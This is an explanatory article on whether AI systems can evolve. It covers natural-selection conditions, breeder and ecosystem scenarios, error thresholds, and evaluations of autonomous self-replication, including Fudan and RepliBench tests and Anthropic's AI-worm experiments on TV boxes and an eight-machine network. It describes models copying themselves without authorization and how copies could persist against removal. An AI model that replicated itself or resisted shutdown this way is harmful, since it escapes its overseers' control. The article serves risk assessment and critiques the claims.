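# Evolutionary adaptation of AI systems: what it requires and whether it matters for safety before general intelligence

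## What it means for an AI system to evolve

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels call AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution "evolvable AI". In a Perspective in the journal PNAS in April 2026, they argue that such systems may soon emerge and could endanger people well before AI reaches general intelligence.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds humans across all cognitive tasks. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, uses the term in this sense in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, its announcement of the paper. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) gives nearly the same definition and adds that academics have no consensus on what would qualify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call AGI "an arbitrary threshold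 in cognitive capacity", in a passage the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. They suggest that a more critical milestone may be the level of complexity at which AI can evolve toward still greater complexity. Their claim therefore depends mainly on the meaning of "evolution", which biologists define more exactly than anyone has defined AGI.

### Three conditions for natural selection

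The standard definition goes back to the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, the last of which was that fitness itself must pass from parents to offspring. That is more than evolution needs, as Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. If tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. Lewontin's later wording avoids the problem, and it comes to this:

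- Variation: the members of a population differ in some trait.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in that trait more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
- Differences in reproduction: some variants leave more offspring than others.

An invented example illustrates all three. Suppose people can download an AI agent from a public library. An agent is a model (here a language model, the kind behind chatbots) combined with instructions, a memory and tools that let it act over many steps. Of the thousand copies running, 990 have the original instruction file (variant A). In the other ten (variant B), somebody has added a line telling the agent to end each job with a note on how to install it. Some people who read the note install another copy by duplicating the one they are using, including its instruction file. Each month the old copies stop running, leaving an average of one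 successor per A and 1.2 per B.

After ten months there are still 990 copies of A and about 62 of B, or 6% of the total. B overtakes A in the 26th month, and after 40 months it makes up about 94% of the population. This can happen without anyone wanting more installation notes, but it depends on all three conditions. If the files were identical, there would be nothing to select. If each new installation began from the original file, the notes would produce more copies of A and the added line would never spread. If readers ignored the notes, the proportions would change only by chance.

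The list omits several things that people associate with evolution, such as scarcity. Variant A never shrinks in the example, and Lewontin made the same point with two strains of bacteria in a surplus of food: the strain that divides faster becomes more common, although neither deprives the other of anything. Inheritance can work through any mechanism, so genes are not necessary. Variation does not have to be random either. Godfrey-Smith allows for changes intended as improvements, but notes that selection may then explain less of the result. A deliberate edit by a programmer or a language model can therefore serve as variation.

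Evolution does not require intelligence either. Lewontin described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues, who combined an enzyme that copies RNA with the building blocks of RNA and a single molecule as a template. Copying mistakes produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute. The mutation was an advantage only when the chemical was present, so a variant's fitness is always relative to an environment. For an AI system, too, fitness means the number of successors that a variant leaves in a given environment, regardless of what its designers wanted.

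Counting successors is a simplification because it leaves out time. Godfrey-Smith gives the case of two types that both split in two, one faster than the other. If the fast type splits every day and the slow type every second day, then after ten days one individual of the fast type has become 1,024 and one of the slow type 32, although every individual that split had exactly two offspring. For software, which a person can copy within minutes or leave idle for months, the rate of copying will often matter more than the number of successors.

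### What a copy can inherit

An organism passes on its genes and not much else. An AI system has many more parts that can carry a difference from one copy to the next. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter in PNAS responding to the Perspective, list prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code and policies, and they would have developers keep records of descent for model merges and deployment settings as well. The main carriers are these:

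- Model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a neural network behaves. They can differ between copies after further training (fine-tuning) or after a merge, which combines the weights of several models.
- Adapters, small add-on files of weights that change a model's behaviour and leave its main weights as they were.
- Prompts, including the standing instructions that an agent receives before any task.
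- Memories, the notes and records that an agent keeps from one session to the next.
- Tool code, meaning the programs that an agent can run, some of which it may have written itself.
- Whole agents, in which a model, its instructions, memory and tools travel together with the settings they run under.

Because these parts can travel separately, each can have its own line of descent. A useful prompt may spread among agents that run on different weights. Lewontin's principles apply at any such level, and selection at one level can conflict with selection at another. In the mould *Aspergillus*, an abnormal form of one cell element suppresses the normal form and displaces it, but a mould that contains only the abnormal form dies. Similarly, text that spreads easily into other agents' memories could make those agents worse at their work, and selection among whole agents would then oppose it.

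Rana and Singh reduce the matter to a question for assessors: "Can this system become a lineage?" This is a better starting point than asking whether a model is "self-evolving", because a system can change a great deal without leaving descendants.

### How evolution differs from training, learning and product development

Most of a language model's abilities come from gradient descent. The procedure calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error on a batch of training examples, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. The update is new weights = old weights − η × gradient, where η sets the size of the step. Each step starts from the result of the last, so there is continuity and the changes accumulate. But there is only one set of weights, so there is no population whose members vary or differ in how many successors they leave.

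Choosing the best of several finished training runs is not enough for models to evolve, because none of them reproduce. Godfrey-Smith discusses a population in which one type dies of disease faster than the other while neither reproduces. The population's composition changes, but such culling is only part of evolution by natural selection. A laboratory that trains ten models and deletes nine has likewise only culled them. It starts to breed models when it makes altered copies of the survivor and selects among those.

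Learning within one instance lacks heredity. *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion‐Model Evolutionary Strategy*, a paper on evolutionary algorithms, makes the conventional distinction that evolution adapts lineages across generations, while learning changes an individual within its lifetime. An agent that corrects its notes after a failed task has learned. Rana and Singh cite a more striking case, Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. Under Lewontin's conditions, this is still change within a single individual. It becomes a step in evolution if somebody, or the agent itself, makes new copies from the altered files and the alterations affect how many copies follow.

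With software that takes very little, since copying a memory file also copies whatever the agent has learned. Biologists call the inheritance of such acquired traits Lamarckian, and Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, worked out how much it changes the speed of adaptation. In their model the members of a lineage choose action *a* with probability *f* and action *b* otherwise. In each generation only one action succeeds, the same one for everybody: *a* with probability *p*, *b* with probability 1 − *p*. Those who chose it leave *m* offspring each and the rest leave none. The lineage's expected logarithmic growth per generation is

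log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* equals *p*. Any other behaviour costs the lineage

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

If *p* = 0.8 and two lineages have *f* fixed at 0.8 and 0.5, the second's log growth rate is lower by about 0.19 per generation, so the first typically gains on it by a factor of 1.2 each generation. The better lineage needs about 24 generations to reach half the population if it starts at 1%, and about 72 if it starts at one in a million. Lo and Zhao prove that this purely Darwinian process can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare enough at the start. When individuals learn and pass on what they learned, the time no longer depends on that initial rarity, because a lineage can improve without waiting for its best members to multiply. In a third process, which Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution,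 individuals generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. This is the fastest of the three if learning is effective enough. All three satisfy Lewontin's conditions, so inheriting what was learned makes the process faster, but it is still evolution.

An evolutionary algorithm also meets every condition. An engineer sets up a population of candidate solutions, scores each with an objective function, and has the program derive new candidates from those that scored well. This is artificial selection, but Godfrey-Smith says that biology attaches no theoretical importance to the division between natural and artificial selection. The conditions also do not require the candidates to be independent. Here they are not, because the engineer decides what counts as success and the copying ends when the program does. The candidates need not be AI systems, and are often just sets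 of numbers that describe a design.

A company's series of releases is the hardest of these cases to classify. Companies offer different models, which provides variation, and some models do better than others. Heredity is weaker, because engineers can train a successor from scratch, redesign much of it at once and adopt methods from a competitor, which leaves the new model without a definite parent. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that natural selection has less influence as large designed changes replace small modifications and as horizontal transfer, the passing of traits between systems that are not parent and copy, mixes the lines of descent. Reproduction also fits badly, because a popular model may run as millions of identical instances without producing a matching number of altered successors.

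Boudry and Friederich treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. They regard Lewontin's conditions as a minimal test, which a process can pass and still be only a marginal case. One of their examples is most computer viruses, which multiply without any source of mutation. By contrast, Hendrycks (2023) holds in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among AI developers already leads to natural selection.

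### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

An engineer's algorithm and a wild population can both meet the three conditions, so we can tell little about danger from the conditions alone. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore distinguish two scenarios in the abstract of their Perspective, as reprinted by The Living Library. In a breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, an open environment determines which variants spread, and no human is in control. Boudry and Friederich had earlier made a similar distinction between domestication and "going feral".

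Researchers disagree about how to classify the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry place it among the techniques that are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry classes it as breeding, because an agent's chance of producing offspring depends largely on its scores in programming tests that people chose. Boudry is right under the definitions above, because humans still control the selection criteria and the copying, though the agents write the variations. An ecosystem can be small and offline. In Tierra, an artificial-life program, digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without human oversight, all inside a sandbox.

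The two sides disagree more deeply about models whose weights anyone can download. These models are easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, since thousands of farmers and dog owners, often without a conscious plan, produced the crop varieties and breeds of the Middle Ages. Boudry also argues that differing tastes make it less likely that all lineages will converge on one type.

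That answer is convincing for traits that users notice and want, but weaker for the installation note in the earlier example, which spreads because it prompts people to make copies, whether or not anyone values it. The answer also leaves out the second half of the definition. A thousand users may each choose deliberately even though no user or company can withdraw a variant that has turned out badly. Libraries of open models lie between the two scenarios because people choose at each step but nobody controls reproduction as a whole.

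Neither side believes that AI systems are already evolving in the wild. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization, but concede that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution". They worry that the ability to self-copy makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

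## Replication: can AI systems copy themselves and keep the copies running?

The most direct route to the ecosystem scenario is autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to new machines and keeps the copies running without human help. By 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all listed this ability among the most serious risks in their safety frameworks.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

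In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine needs in order to build another machine like itself. The task looked paradoxical. A factory is usually more complicated than the things it makes, so one would expect each generation of machines to be simpler than the last. Von Neumann's design avoids this decline with four parts:

- A constructor, which builds any machine whose description it receives, using parts it finds in its surroundings.
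- A copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- A controller, which runs the constructor, then the copier, and finally puts the new description into the new machine.
- A description of the constructor, copier and controller.

Let D stand for the constructor, copier and controller together, and φ(D) for their description. The complete system is D + φ(D). The constructor reads φ(D) and builds a second D, the copier makes a second φ(D), and the controller joins the two. There are now two complete systems, and each can repeat the procedure.

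The system uses the description both as instructions to read and as an object to copy. If the constructor only read it, the new machine would work but could not reproduce, because it would have no description of its own. Including a description of the description would not help, since that would need another description inside it, and so on without end. Copying alone would produce a second description but no machine to read it. Living cells use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for their daughter cells. Von Neumann reached the idea some years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953. The scheme also allows inherited differences, because a change in the description alters the next machine and passes to its offspring.

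Copying a file of model weights is only the copier's part of replication. The weights do nothing until something finds a processor with enough memory, installs the right software, loads the weights and starts the program. In an AI system, the description is the full set of files, including the weights, the program code and the standing instructions, and the copier is an ordinary copy command. The agent itself must act as the controller and do most of the constructor's work, and the new instance must be able to do the same.

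Von Neumann's machine uses parts it finds around it, and software depends on its surroundings even more, because it needs processors, operating systems and electricity. Software can still count as a replicator, since every organism also depends on its environment. But the results of an AI replication test depend heavily on how much the testers decide the environment will supply.

### The parts of autonomous replication

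Moving software between two computers is easy when somebody has prepared both. An AI system that has to manage alone faces several separate problems. Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divide them into four in RepliBench, a set of tests they published in 2025:

- Obtaining resources, above all computing power. Renting a server takes money and often proof of identity.
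- Moving the weights to the new machine. A model with eight billion weights, stored at four bits each, fills about 4 gigabytes, which takes nearly half an hour to send at 20 megabits per second.
- Starting the model there, with software that suits the processor and the operating system.
- Persisting, which means that the copy keeps running for a long time despite crashes, restarts, unpaid bills and people who want to remove it.

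How hard each part is depends on the model. Companies guard the weights of their strongest models, so an agent that runs on one would have to steal them to copy itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a copy could fetch the weights from a public library instead of receiving them from its parent.

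Some agents could replicate without copying any model weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents that run on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for personal AI assistants. Such an agent would need to copy its personality files to a server and get OpenClaw running there with them. OpenClaw agents commonly use a language model hosted by a company, so the files are small and a cheap server is enough. However, the company can stop a copy by closing the account it uses.

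### The reproduction number

An AI system that can occasionally do all of this may still disappear, because copies also stop running. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of successful copies one instance makes before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists use the same measure for infectious diseases. The line can grow if R is above 1. If R is below 1, generations shrink on average and the line dies out, unless a copy inherits a change that raises R in time.

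Suppose an instance tries one new machine a day and lasts 30 days. Then

R = 30 × the chance that an attempt succeeds.

If each copy makes 30 attempts to replicate, more than one in 30 (3.3%) must succeed for the line to grow. At a 2% success rate, each copy produces an average of 0.6 new copies (R = 0.6), and the line dies out. At 5%, R is 1.5 and the line grows.

A copy only counts as successful here if it can make further copies, so every step has to work. If an attempt has four independent steps that each work 40% of the time, it succeeds 2.6% of the time and R is about 0.8. If each step works 50% of the time, R is about 1.9. A moderate improvement at every step can therefore start growth.

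Even when R is above 1, the population may grow slowly or die out. At a 5% success rate, the founding instance has a 21% chance of making no copies, and its line has about a 40% chance of eventually dying out. If the line survives, the number of instances doubles roughly every 25 days. R also depends on how quickly people remove instances. If they remove each one after 15 days, R falls from 1.5 to 0.75, even though the AI system is as capable as before.

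### Tests in 2024 and 2025

Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported successful self-replication in December 2024, in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. The "red line" refers to international statements on AI safety that list self-replication among the few things no AI system should do. The researchers deliberately chose two open-weight models that ranked below the best of the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. They ran each model as an agent that wrote out an explanation, the gaps in its knowledge, its findings, a plan and an action in every round, and planned three steps ahead.

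To succeed, an agent had to leave a separate, working copy of itself running. It had to identify the programs it consisted of and the other software they needed, then rebuild the whole setup. The Llama agent succeeded in 50% of trials and the Qwen agent in 90%. These rates are high, but the task was limited. The researchers gave the agents access to their own weights and to hardware that could run them, and the agents did not have to obtain computing power, get past anyone's defences or keep a copy running for long.

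In 2025, Pan's group extended the work to 32 AI systems, 11 of which replicated themselves. The successful models included one with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

RepliBench covered more of the process. Black and colleagues gave five leading models 86 tasks from the four areas and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication. The models succeeded at many of the components, such as renting servers from cloud providers, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This criterion is generous because, if the attempts are independent, a model can meet it with a success rate of about 7% per attempt. At that rate, it would complete two such steps in a row only about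 once in 200 tries.

AI models have improved so much since 2025 that the failures from that year are weak evidence about current models, but the successes still show that some of the steps never required much capability. AI systems have also succeeded in tests where they had to break into other machines to replicate, including one by the research organisation Palisade. However, Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports an expert's caution that such test environments are easier to break into than real networks.

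### Anthropic's experiments with small models

In a post of 12 October 2026, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, write that small open-weight models may be months away from being able to replicate on cheap devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. The Fortune article *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the largest models, some of which may have more than five trillion parameters, need data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. No company controls where a small open-weight model runs, and one that replicated across such devices would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to switch off.

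Their evidence comes from several experiments, each covering a different part of the process. One tested whether an agent could install a model on unfamiliar hardware, which is frustrating for human programmers too because drivers, software versions and memory limits differ from machine to machine. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, and had to get another model, Llama 3.1 8B, working on hardware that included a Mac, a machine with a gaming graphics card and a small Nvidia circuit board. It read the error messages, wrote its own installation scripts and succeeded on eight of nine hardware types, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

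An ordinary computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, can handle only situations its programmer foresaw. The Qwen agent came closer to von Neumann's constructor, which can build whatever its description specifies. However, the agent built a different model from the one it was running on.

In a related experiment, Zhou and Freeman let agents leave notes for their successors. When an agent failed or became stuck, the researchers' software started a new instance and gave it the earlier notes, error messages and attempted strategies. The success rate rose from 45% in the first of six generations to between 61% and 84% in later ones, without any retraining of the weights. Letting the agents' small model consult a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, made no difference because the small model could not write useful questions.

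#### Fifteen TV boxes

In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, to run a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The model takes up about 13 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, and each box had only 4 gigabytes of memory. So they divided the model by hand and gave each box two of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Working together over a local network, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

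At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes, and a full day produces about 34,000 tokens. An agent could still get something done, since a TV box can run day and night without anyone noticing, but a task that takes a data centre minutes could take days. The experiment shows what cheap hardware can run, but it doesn't test replication, because people set up every box.

The researchers also estimated what a large network of such devices could do. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, had more than two million members at its peak, many of them cheap TV boxes. In groups of 15, two million devices could hold about 133,000 copies of the model. 量子位 gives their combined output as 80,000 tokens per second, comparable to that of 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. At the speed measured on the 15 boxes, the total would be closer to 52,000, and both figures are tiny by the standards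 of an AI company.

Splitting a model across many machines also makes replication harder. If one instance needs 15 machines to run, it has to gain 15 more to produce one offspring. In the worked example, an instance makes one attempt a day over a 30-day lifetime and succeeds 5% of the time, so it gains 1.5 machines on average. That would be only a tenth of an offspring. To replace itself, the instance would need to succeed in half its attempts.

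Smaller models fit on a single device but make more mistakes. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes installing a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on a cheap single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model took up only 768 megabytes and wrote about 13 tokens per second while the computer did its normal work. It passed six of eight checks. In one failure, Saxton had listed three household devices the model could control and told it to refuse all other requests, but it produced a command for a garage light that did not exist. A four-billion-parameter version might have done better, but it needed about 3.6 gigabytes and the computer had only 3 to spare.

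Saxton's test took one evening, used six prompts and involved no copying, so it is only an illustration. But errors of this kind compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time, while one that is right 99% of the time completes them 82% of the time. Zhou and Freeman similarly found that models of up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps of replication but make mistakes when combining them.

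#### The eight-machine network

The closest approach to complete replication was an experiment in a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The researchers started an AI worm on one machine and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each to start the next generation. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

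### Limits and criticism

Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this and treat the success rate as an upper bound for real devices.

GLM-5.2 did not copy itself to the imitation devices, a limitation that bears more directly on whether this was self-replication. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) points out that the devices were too small for GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server. It installed Llama 3.1 8B on each machine instead. In von Neumann's terms, the copies lacked the most important part of the constructor and controller. Without the connection to the server, the eight machines would have had only a small model that was probably too weak to continue. The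 offspring were simpler than the parent, which is the decline that von Neumann set out to avoid.

The trials also cannot be used to estimate R. A worm that starts on one of eight machines can produce at most seven new copies, so the average per instance is below 1 however well the worm works. Outside the laboratory, R would depend on how many suitable machines a worm could reach and how quickly people removed it.

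Zhou and Freeman write, in a line Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". But they warn that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, which they call a rough estimate. If they are right, the separate server may become unnecessary, since a model running on the devices could also direct the copying. However, a model near the top of the size range would have to split itself across several devices and direct the copying at the speed of the TV boxes, and none of the experiments combined these tasks.

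The post also predicts that the number of infected devices would double every few days, which requires an R well above 1. In the worked example, doubling every four days would require 19% of attempts to succeed, giving an R of 5.7. An instance could make up for a lower success rate by making more attempts per day, but a slow model limits those too. If such growth occurred and continued unchecked, one instance would become a million in about 80 days, which is slow for a computer worm and leaves defenders time to respond.

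Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating-system project Rocky Linux and head of the software company CIQ, rejected the whole argument. He wrote that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, and that the researchers had told the programs to spread and deliberately left the target machines unprotected. Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed", as quoted by Nolan, and said it still did not support the headline. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site, raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, viewed the post more favourably, as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

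Kurtzer is right that the eight-machine test did not show self-replication, mainly because the directing model stayed where it was. The missing protection is also a serious objection to the success rate, and therefore to any conclusion about R. The point about instructions carries less weight. It would matter if the claim were that AI systems want to spread, but a replicator doesn't need to want that. People write ordinary worms and release them on purpose, and somebody could do the same with an AI worm. The title also claims only that models "may be" capable of replicating. The weakest part of the case is the step from a laboratory network to commercial devices. It rests on a trend in model capabilities, which is little evidence of how well real devices and their owners would resist.

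### Persistence, inheritance and competition

To evolve, a population needs time and more than one successful round of copying. None of these experiments followed self-made copies for months in an environment where people were trying to remove them. Pan's agents only had to produce a working copy, and the worm in the eight-machine network could not spread further once it had reached every machine. On real devices, copies would have to survive restarts and software updates. They would also have to move gigabytes of data, and 量子位 mentions internet providers noticing this traffic as a possible defence. Black and colleagues found that models from early 2025 struggled to maintain lasting deployments, and the newer experiments did not repeat that test under realistic conditions.

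The experiments also provide little evidence about inherited differences. Pan and colleagues wanted faithful copies. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, notes passed from one generation to the next and improved the results, but the researchers' software started each new instance and gave it the notes. Better notes led to more successful installations, but they did not give an instance more descendants than its rivals.

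To observe selection among self-copying AI systems, researchers would have to let at least two heritable variants spread through the same limited set of machines and count both over many generations. All the tests described here involved only one kind of replicator at a time, with no competitors.

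## Heredity and variation: what copies must pass on

Self-copying AI systems could evolve only if their copies inherited differences. If copying makes too many errors, good variants break down faster than selection can multiply them, and if it makes none, selection soon runs out of variation to act on. Software usually has too few copying errors, unlike early life, which had to cope with too many.

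### The error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen found an error threshold, a copying error rate above which selection can no longer preserve hereditary information.

To derive it, take a message of *L* symbols, which could be letters of RNA or characters in a file. If the copying process gets each symbol wrong with probability *u*, a whole copy is free of errors with probability (1 − *u*)ᴸ. Suppose the best version leaves σ times as many copies as any other, and ignore the rare errors that restore it by luck. For each copy that an inferior version leaves, the best version leaves σ copies, of which σ(1 − *u*)ᴸ are intact on average. The best version can hold its place only if

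σ(1 − *u*)ᴸ > 1.

When *u* is small, ln(1 − *u*) is close to −*u*, so taking logarithms gives a limit on the length of the message:

*L* < ln σ / *u*.

With σ = 10 and *u* = 0.001, the limit is about 2,300 symbols. Accuracy affects the limit much more than the size of the advantage does. Raising σ from 10 to 100 only doubles it, while cutting the error rate *u* to 0.0001 raises it tenfold.

The best version becomes rare well before the limit. In this model, its share of the population settles at (σ(1 − *u*)ᴸ − 1)/(σ − 1). With the same σ and *u*, its share is 30% for a message of 1,000 symbols and 4% for one of 2,000. The rest are its damaged descendants.

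*Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* (Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry, 2014) explains why the threshold is a problem for theories of the origin of life. An error rate of 1%, already optimistic for early RNA, limits a sequence to about 100 letters, enough to specify a protein of only 33 amino acids. The limit is looser if some errors do no harm. If a share λ of errors is harmless and errors act independently, the limit becomes ln σ / (*u*(1 − λ)). If selection has to preserve only the molecule's folded shape rather than its exact sequence, the tolerable error rate rises from 3.3% to 5.3% for one RNA enzyme and from 4.2% to 14.4% for another. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* (Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg, 2005) showed that harmless errors can loosen the limit only so much, contrary to an earlier calculation.

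A population can survive crossing the error threshold. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) gives an example in which one type leaves three offspring and another leaves two, but errors damage the fitter type's offspring twice as often. When errors spoil half of the fitter type's offspring and a quarter of the other's, both leave 1.5 intact offspring. If the error rate rises further, the less fit but more error-tolerant type takes over, and the population keeps growing. A population of AI replicators that copied themselves badly could similarly lose a complex ability and keep spreading without it.

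### Exact copying and fragile programs

Ordinary file copying makes far fewer errors than the threshold allows. A model with eight billion weights at four bits each has 32 billion bits. If every bit mattered and σ were 10, selection could preserve the model as long as copying got fewer than one bit in 14 billion wrong. Computers can meet this standard by comparing the copy's checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, with the original's and repeating any copy that does not match.

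But exact copying produces no variation. In the earlier example of the agent that leaves installation notes, variant B takes over, and then nothing changes unless somebody edits a file.

Random errors would be a poor source of new variants because most of them damage a program. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) examines random changes to 22 programs, 14 of them production software, in both source code and the lower-level instructions that processors run. More than 30% of the changes did not affect the programs' test results. Software is therefore less brittle than its reputation suggests, but most changes still altered what a program did. If 30% of single changes are harmless and their effects are independent, 9% of programs survive two changes and about 0.2% survive five. This is why the designer of Tierra gave its digital organisms an instruction set that tolerates random changes.

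Evolvability is a system's capacity to produce inherited variants that work and are sometimes better. It depends on what proportion of variants still work and what proportion improve on the parent. If one variant in 10,000 is better, a lineage needs an average of 10,000 trials per improvement, but if one in 20 is better, it needs only 20. Harmless changes don't improve anything by themselves, but they let a lineage reach improvements that are several changes away without failing on the way. A completely robust system couldn't improve, however, because no change would have any effect.

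Model weights tolerate small changes better than program code does. Developers routinely round them from 16 bits to four, which alters nearly every weight, and the model still works. But random changes of that size rarely improve a model, because it has billions of weights and very few combinations of changes would help with any given task.

### Where useful variants come from

AI developers can use fine-tuning instead of random changes. Fine-tuning follows the gradient toward fewer errors, so a large share of the resulting models work. Developers can also merge models, for instance by averaging their weights. Merging resembles sexual reproduction because the new model has more than one parent and can combine abilities that arose in separate lines. It works best when the parents descend from the same base model.

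Language models have made it much easier to vary text and code. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman et al., 2022) proposed using them as a source of mutations. A model trained on human programs can suggest changes a programmer might make, such as renaming a variable everywhere it occurs or adding a function and the lines that call it. Random mutation would need several lucky changes at once to do the same. Evolutionary systems built around language models now depend on this ability.

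The same method works for prompts. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread because the agents that adopt them pass them on. To create such ideas, the researchers gave the language model Kimi K2.5 a pool of prompts and a score for how well each had spread between agents. The model rewrote the prompts, the researchers tested the new versions, and the cycle repeated for several generations. Agents also alter their memories whenever they take notes, without anyone intending to create a variant.

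Changes like these are far from random, which affects the pattern of inheritance. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared the metadata, such as licence, language and task, of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did. But siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, were more alike than a parent and its offspring. If mutations were random, we would expect the opposite, because two rounds of changes separate siblings and only one separates a parent from its offspring.

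The likely explanation is that different developers make the same changes. Descendants tended to drop other languages in favour of English, adopt more permissive licences and have shorter documentation. Such a trend can occur across a whole family of models even if no variant leaves more descendants than another, so it is not evidence of selection by itself. The study also measured descriptions of models rather than their weights, and developers who use the same template will write similar descriptions of quite different models.

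### Blind, learned and chosen changes

A copying error in an agent's instruction file would be a blind mutation, because it happens regardless of what the agent needs. The file could also change in the two other ways that Lo and Zhao model. The agent could add a lesson from its work (Lamarckian variation), or it could test several versions and give its successor the best one (agent-directed variation).

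To compare the speed of the three processes, they let the environment change suddenly so that the best value of *f*, the probability of choosing action *a*, moves from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new value and the rest have the old one. The processes then differ as follows:

- Darwinian: nobody's *f* changes. The population improves only because the rare type's expected log growth is higher by 0.081 per generation.
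- Lamarckian: in each generation, the others also close 10% of the remaining gap by learning, and their offspring inherit the improvement.
- Agent-directed: before learning, they create one or more variants. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, anywhere from nothing to half, and an evaluator picks the one closest to the new optimum.

Lo and Zhao simulated each process 200,000 times and calculated the average number of generations the population needed to reduce its loss of growth to a given fraction of its initial value.

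| Remaining loss | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

The Darwinian population takes 125 generations to reach 10%, but only another 20 to reach 1%. Most of the time passes while the rare type becomes common, a wait that learning avoids. After that, learning has only a small advantage, and selection would have the faster long-run rate if individuals closed less than about 7.8% of the gap per generation.

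The extra speed of agent-directed evolution depends heavily on the model's assumption that every variant moves in the right direction. Many real edits make a program or prompt worse. With one variant there is nothing to choose between, so the entire improvement from 22 generations to 6.2 comes from this assumption. The model also assumes that the evaluator never makes a mistake, and it leaves out blind mutation, so the Darwinian population can only spread what it already has.

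Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. If it aimed for *f* = 0.7 when the optimum was 0.6, the lineage would settle at 0.7, and its log growth would stay about 0.023 per generation below the optimum. Testing more variants would only get it there sooner. Individuals with *f* = 0.6 would eventually outgrow this lineage, but if they started as one in 10,000, they would need roughly 400 generations to make up half the population. An agent that designs its successors can therefore change them quickly without making them fitter.

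### Horizontal transfer

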